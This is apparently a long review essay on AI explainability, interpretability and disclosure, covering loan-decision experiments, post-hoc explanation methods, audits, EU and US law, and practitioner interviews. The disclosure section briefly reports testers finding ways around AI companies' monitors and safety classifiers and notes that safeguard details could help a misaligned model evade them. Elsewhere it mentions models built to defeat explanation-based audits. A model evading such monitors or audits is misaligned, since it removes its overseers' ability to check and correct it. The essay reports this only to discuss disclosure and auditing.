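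People may also skip explanations because they underestimate their value. In a second experiment, the AI rated a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, since a rating based on the gap would probably be too pessimistic. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. When Chan guided them through the reasoning, it rose by 23.7%.

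This example also shows how an explanation can improve a decision. The officer knows something the model doesn't, and the explanation shows whether that knowledge matters. Many laboratory tasks give participants no such knowledge, so their results may understate how much explanations could help an experienced officer.

### Justifying and contesting decisions

An applicant who receives a justification usually cannot check it, and the lender has an interest in making it sound acceptable. Rozario and Čevora point out that a company with a biased model could try several explanation methods and present the one that did not reveal the bias. An auditor could run LIME or SHAP herself, but Slack and colleagues designed their models to defeat this kind of check. Comparing the model's decisions for real applicants from different groups would be a better test. A post-hoc explanation is therefore weak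 evidence that a lender's reasons were acceptable, even if it sometimes states them accurately.

Contesting a decision may require less. Suppose a lender says it would have approved an applicant if her debts had been below £8,000, and she owes only £3,000. She has found an error in her file, even though she knows almost nothing about the model. Counterfactual explanations like this one are useful because they give a threshold that the applicant can compare with her own records. They help less when the file is correct but the model's logic is at fault, unless they happen to include a feature that should not count.

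There is little direct evidence. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) asked people about explanations of loan decisions and targeted advertising, and found that counterfactuals were unpopular with users, though popular among academics. But people can dislike a useful explanation. A better test would give people decisions that contain known mistakes and count how many of the mistakes they find, which is closer to what Belton and colleagues did for the Financial Conduct Authority.

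### Discovering patterns

Scientists sometimes explain a model to learn about what it predicts. Rozario and Čevora cite a study in which explanations of a model helped researchers find previously unknown X-ray features that predict knee pain. It is unclear how much such a finding shows.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that testing a model's reliability and an explanation's faithfulness shows less than people assume. The first test checks the model's predictions against what happens in the world, and the second checks the explanation against the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its predictions through the same process that produces the outcomes. Making both tests stricter doesn't help, because even a perfectly accurate model could rely on correlations unrelated to the causes. For example,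 a faithful explanation of the pneumonia networks would have shown that asthma lowers the predicted risk, even though asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but they think a pattern should count as one only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested by experiment. The knee-pain features meet the last condition, since researchers can look for them in new patients. Given the Bank of England results, though, a scientist who investigates only the top ten features may miss the ones that matter.

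### Can an approximation be good enough?

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that critics ask for too much. Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than its black box must be wrong in some cases. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that for many models an explanation cannot be entirely true, and should be judged instead by whether it helps the people concerned understand the model. He considers simplified approximations the best way to achieve this.

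*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for science, which often advances through deliberate simplifications. Oh accepts approximate explanations if researchers acknowledge their limits and test what they suggest. This is compatible with Oh's later paper with Jin, which also requires evidence from outside the model.

Oh also cites mathematical results showing that, for most models of any complexity, finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required quickly becomes impractical. Critics take this as a reason to distrust the explanations people actually use. Defenders can answer that exact explanations were never available, so it's unfair to reject approximate ones for being inexact. Bilodeau and colleagues' work offers some support for a middle position, since methods designed for a specific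 question did better than general-purpose attributions.

The defence is convincing when the purpose is narrow and someone can check the result. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on message headers needs only a rough explanation, because retraining will test the suspicion, and a scientist can run an experiment. The defence is weaker for the applicant, who cannot find out where the approximation fails, and for the doctor, who must decide about a patient now.

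The argument that nothing better exists also depends on which alternatives are considered. No readable model performs as well as an opaque one on images and language, but a hospital or a lender could show its staff the prediction alone. In the less biased experiments, that worked about as well as adding an explanation. Rozario and Čevora would instead give users evidence from rigorous validation. An experiment could compare this evidence with explanations by giving one group of doctors explanations and another group the model's error rates for similar patients.

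## How much should developers disclose about a system?

Transparency includes releasing a model's error rates. A doctor, for example, can weigh a model's advice against its error rates for similar patients only if the developer has measured and released them.

### What to disclose, and to whom

Developers can disclose information about every stage of a system's development and use, from the data they trained it on to any harm it caused after release. The table lists the main kinds of information, with an example of who might use each.

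| Information | Who might use it |
|---|---|
| That AI is in use | An applicant deciding whether to ask for a person to review her case |
| Purpose and limits | A hospital checking that a tool suits its patients |
| Training data | A researcher looking for groups missing from the data |
| Architecture, code and weights | A researcher trying to reproduce or study the model |
| Test results | A company choosing between two models |
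| Incidents | A regulator looking for faults that recur across companies |
| Effects after release | A legislator deciding whether to restrict a use |

Developers need not give everyone the same detail. A lender might tell all applicants that a model will score them, give the regulator error rates for each group of borrowers, and let only an auditor see individual records.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a disclosure scheme for the models that AI companies use in their own research and engineering. They want developers to report what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and who oversees them. Some of their questions are specific, such as whether the models usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the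 training process a human expert reviews. Developers would publish summaries and give the details to auditors and regulators.

### Reasons to disclose

Outsiders can find faults that developers have missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that guard their models. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. These examples support giving specialists access, but are weaker evidence for publishing the same material.

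Disclosure also makes a developer more accountable by creating a record of its claims. If a company states that an expert reviews every change to its training process, and an incident shows otherwise, customers and regulators can cite the statement against it. People may also work more carefully when they expect a check. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they anticipated an audit.

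Customers need information to choose between systems, but it helps them only if developers report comparable information. A hospital learns little by comparing two tools' error rates if the developers tested them on different groups of patients.

Researchers need data and code to repeat each other's work. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) describes the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, the data should have a permanent identifier, a clear access procedure, a shared format, and enough background for someone else to use it correctly. Accessible data need not be public, since the procedure can include rules about who may see it.

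### Reasons to hold back

Companies most often cite trade secrets as a reason not to disclose. For example, competitors could infer an AI company's research strategy, or that it has started training a new model, from how it divides its computing power between internal and public use. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing such facts after a short delay or in summary form, and sharing the details with auditors under confidentiality agreements. Delay works well for secrets that soon lose their value, but less well for a training method that gives a company an advantage for years.

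Disclosure can also help people defeat a system. Kemper and Kolkman note that publishing all of an algorithm's code may help people abuse it, and that even Reddit, which they count among the most transparent companies, keeps some of its code closed. Details of an AI company's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. But this is mainly a reason to withhold mechanisms rather than results. A lender can publish its error rate for each age group without revealing which details an applicant should alter to get approved, and an AI company can report how often testers got past its safeguards without publishing the prompts that worked.

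Privacy is harder to protect because the most informative data may be about other people. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Facebook's News Feed, which relates each user's data to everyone else's. An outsider would learn nothing from the algorithm alone, and disclosing the data would violate users' privacy. An auditor could examine both in a secure environment and publish only totals, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

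The expense of disclosure also matters, particularly for small developers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the tests they want companies to report are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They propose reporting scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They doubt this would burden the largest companies much, because those companies already publish similar scores when they release a model.

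Charnock and colleagues also count damage to reputation as a risk of disclosure. A company that admits to leaving its models largely unsupervised may attract criticism, and summaries can't entirely prevent that. The company therefore has a reason to stay silent, though others have little reason to accept this. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies benefit from finding worrying practices before they lead to an incident.

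### Access for auditors only

Many of these replies rely on auditors, who can examine sensitive material without publishing it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors of the leading AI companies need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs as well as access to the models. Giving them all this creates new opportunities for leaks, theft and sabotage, so the paper also calls for secure channels and legal safeguards.

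Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits.

It also matters who decides what auditors can publish. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, fearing that findings might reveal trade secrets, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). A month earlier, the heads of both companies had said they would welcome outside evaluators. In response, a letter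 backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements, The News International reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Some cuts are surely justified, but readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to redact or summarise published results to protect intellectual property or safety. Readers would know more if auditors could at least state how many findings a company had removed and why.

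Disclosing only to the government has a similar weakness. If the agency that receives the information loses its independence, the public can't easily check what the agency does with it. PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that the White House had asked officials at the US centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office.

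### Seeing a system and governing it

Even complete and honest disclosure may achieve little. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that calls for transparency assume that observing a system gives people insight into it, and that this insight lets them govern the system and hold it to account. They describe ten ways this can fail.

Sometimes people see a system without understanding it. An organisation can, intentionally or not, release so many documents that nobody finds the important ones. Even people with full access may not understand a system. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers could not say precisely where the problem arose. Disclosures also go out of date quickly, since a copy of the code and data describes a learning system at only one moment.

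In other cases people understand a system but cannot change it. Exposure works by shaming those responsible, but some industries can withstand it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which had so far resisted calls to open up. Relying on disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it, compare it with what other companies release, and act on it.

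Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of inside it. They define a system as including the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as its code and data. At a lender, those people include the managers who set the cut-off score and the officers who can override a refusal. If officers overrode refusals mainly for customers they knew personally, nobody would learn this from the model's formula.

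They conclude that looking inside a system is sometimes unnecessary and never enough. The examples support this well, but they do not show that developers should disclose less. An outsider could discover the pattern of overrides only if the lender released its records, so looking across a system may require more disclosure than looking inside it. Even a regulator with the power to punish a lender needs evidence to do so.

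Kemper and Kolkman argue that transparency achieves little without a critical audience, people informed enough to examine what a developer releases and willing to question it. They draw on a study of eight models used in government and industry, including the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions whose details anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people read the documentation. They also felt that people became less inclined to dispute the model's results once it was open. If they were right, openness increased trust in the model but did not lead to much more testing of it.

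Another case was Pensim2, a British model whose reviewers included the US Congressional Budget Office. The Budget Office used the same type of model, so it was competent to review Pensim2 but unlikely to criticize the whole approach. Expertise was limited even among Pensim2's developers, one of whom worked with the model's equations but had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place".

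These are impressions from interviews and observation, and nobody measured whether people challenged the 2050 Calculator less. The small readership is also not a serious problem by itself, because a few good critics can protect everyone else if they can make their findings known and somebody has to respond. An auditor who may neither publish a fault nor demand its correction is a critical audience only in a limited sense.

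### Does the demand for disclosure depend on technical knowledge?

If only experts can use most of what developers disclose, experts may also be the only people who want it. Two studies from November 2026 provide a rough test of this.

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as cited sources, privacy information, public documentation and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. "Transparency" here is broader than disclosure because it includes explanations of individual answers.

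| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the features (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average share who said a feature was available | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

The three groups considered the features about equally important, but users were much less likely to think their tools had them. For instance, 80% of builders but only 66% of users said privacy information was available. This may be partly because builders know where to look. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether their tool had undergone an independent audit, and the availability figures exclude such answers.

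The similar ratings suggest that technical knowledge has little effect on how much people want transparency. But a person's job is only a rough guide to their technical knowledge. Smith and colleagues also divided respondents into low (274) and high (126) expertise in coding and AI, but they report no results comparing the two groups.

Respondents could also rate every feature as important without having to choose between them, and every group gave every feature an average of at least 3.97 out of 5. The features differed more when respondents saw a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and had to pick the three they would find most useful. An explanation was chosen by 74% and sources by 64%, compared with 6% each for public documentation and independent audits.

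The task affected these choices. When users asked about a headache instead, the share who wanted a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to select a model for a product, the share choosing at least one item about how developers build and oversee the system rose from 56% to 77%. But the builders' list left out two of the six other options, which could explain part of that rise.

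Bjelogrlic, Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, tested the effect of technical knowledge more directly. They held six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals for a mixed panel that included health professionals, patients, carers, medical students and software developers, with 20 to 29 people at each session. At the start, 13 of the 29 respondents had never heard of AI transparency, yet 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important. Since only four respondents gave lower ratings, at least nine of the 13 who were new to the idea rated it important or very important.

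In the third workshop, participants rated from 1 to 10 the minimum transparency they would need to accept each of five uses of AI. In the fourth, they heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on black boxes and on what explanation methods can and cannot do, then rated the same uses again. No use's average rating rose by more than 0.25 points, while individual ratings typically varied by 2 to 4 points (one standard deviation). Bjelogrlic and colleagues report no detectable change. They nevertheless write in their discussion that participants wanted more transparency as their technical understanding grew, a claim these ratings do not support.

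The system's use made more difference than the briefing did. After the briefing, the average requirement was 6.5 for a chatbot that gives the public information and 7.7 for a system that recommends treatment. The briefing's smaller effect is only weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter, because the panel was small, its members had volunteered, and 20 minutes is not long enough to make anyone an expert.

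The panel was selective in what it asked for. In the second workshop, participants sorted possible requirements by priority. Documentation of the training data was called essential by 68%, independent audits by 52%, and information about environmental impact by only 4%. They later rejected a proposal to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. The most popular requirement, which 84% called essential, was the ability to have a person review an automated decision. This is not strictly disclosure, but it gives patients a way to act on what they learn, which Ananny and Crawford found missing from many calls for transparency.

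The two studies suggest that people without technical knowledge want disclosure about as much as experts do, but have more trouble finding it. Neither study observed whether people would read what they asked for, and the loan-officer experiments give some reason to doubt that they would. A longer model card would do little for the two-thirds of users who have never heard of model cards. Smith and colleagues recommend keeping such documents for the people who use them and giving everyone else the same information in a form they can find and understand.

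## Which of the three does the law require?

The main European and American laws require disclosure, reasons or both, but none of those discussed here requires an interpretable model. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right to have a person review some automated decisions, which is the requirement the Geneva panel most often called essential. It also lets them contest those decisions. They can't do so effectively without knowing why a decision went against them, so the GDPR also gives them a right to information.

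### What the GDPR requires a lender to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. Lawyers disputed for years whether this was a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions such a right only in its non-binding preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that Article 15 does give a right to an explanation.

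This is the case of the Austrian consumer whose credit score cost her a mobile phone contract, worth €10 a month. The scoring firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain her score. When she tried to enforce the ruling, another court asked an expert what the firm had to hand over. The expert listed:

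- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the formula that produced the score;
- the value the firm gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so she could check the rest.

This would have given her most of the model. The CJEU instead required the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. A lender therefore cannot comply just by publishing its model, and it cannot refuse because the model is too complex to explain.

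The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness, so a clear but false explanation would not comply. The applicant must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used. This is a problem for Faithful Defense, because the conditions it adds to hide a secret rule can make her think the rule used data that it ignored.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, so it would distinguish models A and B, which have identical SHAP charts. The court left national judges to decide whether such an explanation is enough in a given case.

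A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might argue that a loan officer made the final decision. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, limits this defence. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. But if the officer treats the score as only one factor among several, the applicant probably has no right to an explanation under Article 15.

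### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover a system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A provider can meet most of this duty with documents. The article also requires the system itself to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output".

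That clause comes closest to requiring interpretability, but it concerns the output, not the model. A loan officer can interpret a score of 580 from a table of default rates for each range of scores. The article requires information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques among the ways to comply, which suggests that a black box with post-hoc explanations could pass. No court has tested this reading, because the article does not apply yet.

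These instructions go to the lender, not to a refused applicant. Article 26 would help the applicant more. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, it requires deployers to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were the late arrival of technical standards and the delay in setting up national authorities.

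The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that introduces a credit model in 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore avoid Article 13 indefinitely. The scope of the exemption will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

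Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbots and similar systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty does not cover systems that work only in the background. A lender's chatbot must therefore identify itself as AI, but Article 50 does not require anyone to mention the model that scores the application. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, though those with systems already on the market in August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

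*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI output, so it applies to some cases that the GDPR does not cover. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that this may limit its practical effect.

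BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively, but the law's wording may allow something weaker. A lender could tell an applicant that her score fell below its limit, that an officer saw no reason to override it, and that her debts counted most against her. This covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model turned her debts into a score.

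It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the Omnibus postponed only certain sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth, and the general starting date remained 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), so the right appears to be in force. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among the postponed sections. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act, so it could cover Article 86. A lender could use either point to dispute a claim in December 2026, so an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR if it covers her case.

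### The reasons a US lender must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives an applicant who is refused credit a right to reasons, whether a person or a model refused her. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must either give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender must name the "principal reason(s)", and it is not enough to cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits.

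These reasons can be brief. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Lenders may also choose among methods for selecting reasons. In one method, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

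A lender using model A and a lender using model B could therefore both list "income" and "length of credit history". Both notices would be true, but the applicant couldn't tell from either one whether fixing one problem was enough. The explanation the CJEU suggested would include that information.

In 2022, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular stating that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. This came close to restricting which models a lender could choose. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including this circular. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the CFPB withdrew several items on credit denials involving AI or complex models.

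The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which is binding in its own right. According to the NCLC, a US consumer law centre, the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its notice. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, says the withdrawal may not be final. A lender whose model is too complex to explain must still give each refused applicant specific reasons, although the CFPB has withdrawn its explicit warning about this duty.

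### Laws about the largest models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies to disclose information about their models, but not to give reasons for the models' outputs. It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also describe publicly how they manage catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These reports are legally required, whereas the external audits that large AI companies have promised are voluntary.

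Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Readers of the redacted evaluations discussed earlier were not guaranteed such a description. The EU AI Act has its own documentation rules for general-purpose models, including a public summary of the training content. A refused applicant would learn nothing about her case under either set of rules, even if the lender had built its scoring system on one of these models.

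### Does any of these laws favour interpretable models?

The table compares the duties and applies each to a refused applicant.

| Duty | Can documents or notices alone meet it? | Does it require reasons for a single decision? | What the applicant can get in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | No | Yes | An explanation, if the decision was automated |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Mostly | No | Nothing |
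| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, for chatbots | No | Notice that a chatbot is AI |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes | Possibly an explanation |
| Regulation B (US) | No | Yes | The principal reasons |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | No | Nothing about her case |

None of these laws contains either of Rudin's proposed mandates, the partial ban on black boxes or the reporting rule. The UAE central bank's rule that banks must fully understand third-party models comes closer, though a bank might argue that it can understand a model well enough without being able to follow every calculation.

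A duty to give reasons can still make interpretable models more attractive. A lender with a two-rule model can quote the rule that an applicant met, while one with a neural network has to produce an explanation and show that it is faithful to the model. The financial regulator that approached IBM's *AI Explainability 360* team had already seen explainability rules affect lenders' choices in this way. This effect does not show whether the law also leads developers to write explanations that people can use.

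### An experiment with 194 developers

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this with students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Of the students on the course, 63% had done an internship, research or a job in data science, and 29% had worked in industry as a data scientist or software engineer. All the students did the task as homework, which took about eight hours, and 194 of the 210 let the researchers analyse their work.

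The task was to explain a hypothetical low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would photograph a patient's eye, and a neural network would rate the disease from 0 to 4. Participants received the trained network and a dataset, and had to write a general explanation of the device, such as a handbook, and an explanation of one patient's result. Beforehand, they had 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab on explainability and transparency, mostly about techniques such as LIME.

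In the first experiment, 124 participants were randomly assigned one of six versions of a policy. The short version was one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for plain-language documentation, notice that a system is in use, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long version added a list of specific requirements. Both came in three forms, one giving human-AI collaboration as the policy's purpose, one giving the dignity of individuals, and one giving no purpose.

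| Stated purpose | Short policy | Long policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 participants | 20 participants |
| Human-AI collaboration | 24 participants | 17 participants |
| Dignity | 26 participants | 20 participants |

These participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades. In the second experiment, run in another semester, all 70 participants received the long list, and their grades depended on following it. The researchers also told them to write the handbook for nurses and the individual explanation for patients.

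Nahar and colleagues scored each solution on nine of the policy's requirements and looked for four common faults. They used a language model to recheck part of the scoring and corrected 92 of 868 labels. Two people independently scored another sample of 40 explanations and agreed almost perfectly.

The wording of the policy made little difference to what participants wrote. They tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version of the policy asked for it. They seem to have written what they already knew how to write. In 98% of the individual explanations, they marked the parts of the eye image that influenced the network, often without explaining how to read the markings.

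Grading raised compliance with most requirements, but only 20% of graded participants reported which personal data the system had used, and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm. The first figure is worrying because the CJEU expects people to be able to understand which of their data went into a decision. In the first experiment, participants often claimed to have complied when they clearly hadn't.

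The explanations also remained hard to understand. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of solutions required knowledge of machine learning, such as what a confusion matrix is (a table of a model's right and wrong answers). Of the individual explanations for patients, 22% used unexplained medical terms. Some made no sense even to experts, such as one participant's printout of the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

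Another common fault, found in 66% of solutions, was to describe the model without considering how people would use the device. Participants might report lower accuracy for some groups of patients, for example, without telling nurses to take extra care with them. Grading significantly reduced only this one of the four faults, mainly in the handbooks. The policy's questions about harm and reporting seem to have made participants think about more than the model.

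No solution complied fully, partly because of a requirement to write at an eighth-grade reading level. Only four individual explanations met it, and no participant met it in both explanations. The researchers measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The reading-level test may be too strict for medical writing. Nahar and colleagues praise one explanation that names the disease, says it can lead to blindness and tells the patient to seek urgent care. Its three-sentence summary averages about 13.7 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word, which gives a reading grade of about 11. Words like "retinopathy" raise the score even when the message is clear. The jargon and missing information are therefore stronger evidence of bad explanations than the near-universal failure on reading level.

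The experiment also does not show what developers would have written without a policy, because every participant received one. The second experiment both specified the audience and added grades, so either change could have improved the results. The second policy no longer asked participants to name the responsible organisation, and the share who did so hardly changed, which is some evidence that grading caused the improvement.

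The researchers also judged whether the explanations were understandable themselves, without asking nurses or patients, and they acknowledge that they may have been more critical than ordinary users. The participants had no access to medical experts and risked a bad grade, a much milder penalty than a fine. A lender would normally have compliance staff and lawyers review what its developers wrote. The results are therefore better evidence about developers working from a written policy alone than about regulated companies.

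Even so, some participants wrote good explanations with the same training and time. Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers suggest concrete techniques, such as interviewing users, and that developers test their explanations on the people who will read them. Medical students practise on actors who play patients, and a lender could similarly show a draft refusal letter to a few members of the public and ask what they would do next, but none of the laws above requires it to.

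## What do practitioners mean by the terms, and which do they value?

Developers whose employer asks for an explainable model have to decide what "explainable" means before they choose a method. When researchers ask practitioners to define explainability, some describe a readable model, some describe reasons for a model's outputs, and a few describe information about how developers built the model.

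### One word, several meanings

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on language technology, such as systems that detect hate speech or match CVs to jobs. Their participant list has ten people in industry and five at universities, though elsewhere they count nine and six. Ten of the 15 associated explainability with a model's outputs, that is, with saying why it made a prediction. Ten associated interpretability with the model's internals, regardless of any particular output. Yet seven said the two words were interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have associated explainability with outputs.

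The people in industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics. There were so few academics that one or two unusual answers could produce that difference. A real difference would not be surprising, though, since academics read more of the literature, which is contradictory.

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, to define explainability in the context of their own work. The definitions fell into four groups:

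- transparency and trust: five people wanted users to accept a system, or engineers to know its limits;
- decision-making: six wanted people to see how a system reached a result, so that they could approve it or debug it;
- insight into the model: a few wanted to show which data and features a model uses and what effect they have;
- safety and bias: one, an architect working on autonomous driving, wanted to make sure that a system was not biased against people.

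Sorting the answers by the property they describe shows how far apart they can be.

| Interviewee | What explainability means to them | Which demand this is |
|---|---|---|
| AI architect, face recognition | Turning a black box into a white box that practitioners can understand | Interpretability |
| AI ethics specialist, car industry | Extra output that shows users which parts of the input mattered | Explainability |
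| Data manager, AI supplier | Explaining the data that went into building the model | Transparency |

If a manager asked these three people for explainability, each would do something different. The fourteen interviews show that practitioners use all of these meanings, but are too few to show how common each one is.

Older interviews, from before today's chatbots existed, suggest that practitioners also think of interpretability as something people do together. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. One engineer said that interpretability "is about communication between people". The researchers sorted the people involved into builders, who design and test models; breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, who look for faults; and consumers, such as doctors and bank staff, who use the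 outputs.

This cooperation often began before there was a model. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors together wrote a "model white paper" that explained what each feature meant and why using it would not break the law. A data scientist in finance said winning the trust of audit and legal staff had given the team more freedom to choose its models. By that standard, a two-rule credit model is not enough on its own, because the compliance officer still has to understand why the lender chose those rules.

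### When explainability is a requirement

Dhaini and colleagues asked people whether explainability had been a main requirement in their projects, essential to the system, or an added feature that improved users' experience and trust. Seven of the 15 said it was a main requirement, five said it was an added feature and three said it was neither. The seven included people working on finance, on a project with medical data and on matching CVs to jobs.

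Seven in 15 is a poor estimate of how often language projects require explainability. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to 70%. But the researchers looked for people with experience of explainable language technology, contacted 94, and interviewed the few who agreed, plus one whom an interviewee recommended. Such people probably work on projects that need explanations more often than other developers do, so the share among all developers is likely lower. The three who answered "neither" are more informative, because they show that even specialists work on projects where explainability plays no part. A survey in *Position* (2026) has a similar limitation, because all 34 of its researchers and practitioners had direct experience with explainability methods.

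*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an international survey, provides some support from a broader group. It found that practitioners' main quality requirements included explainability, data quality and model reliability.

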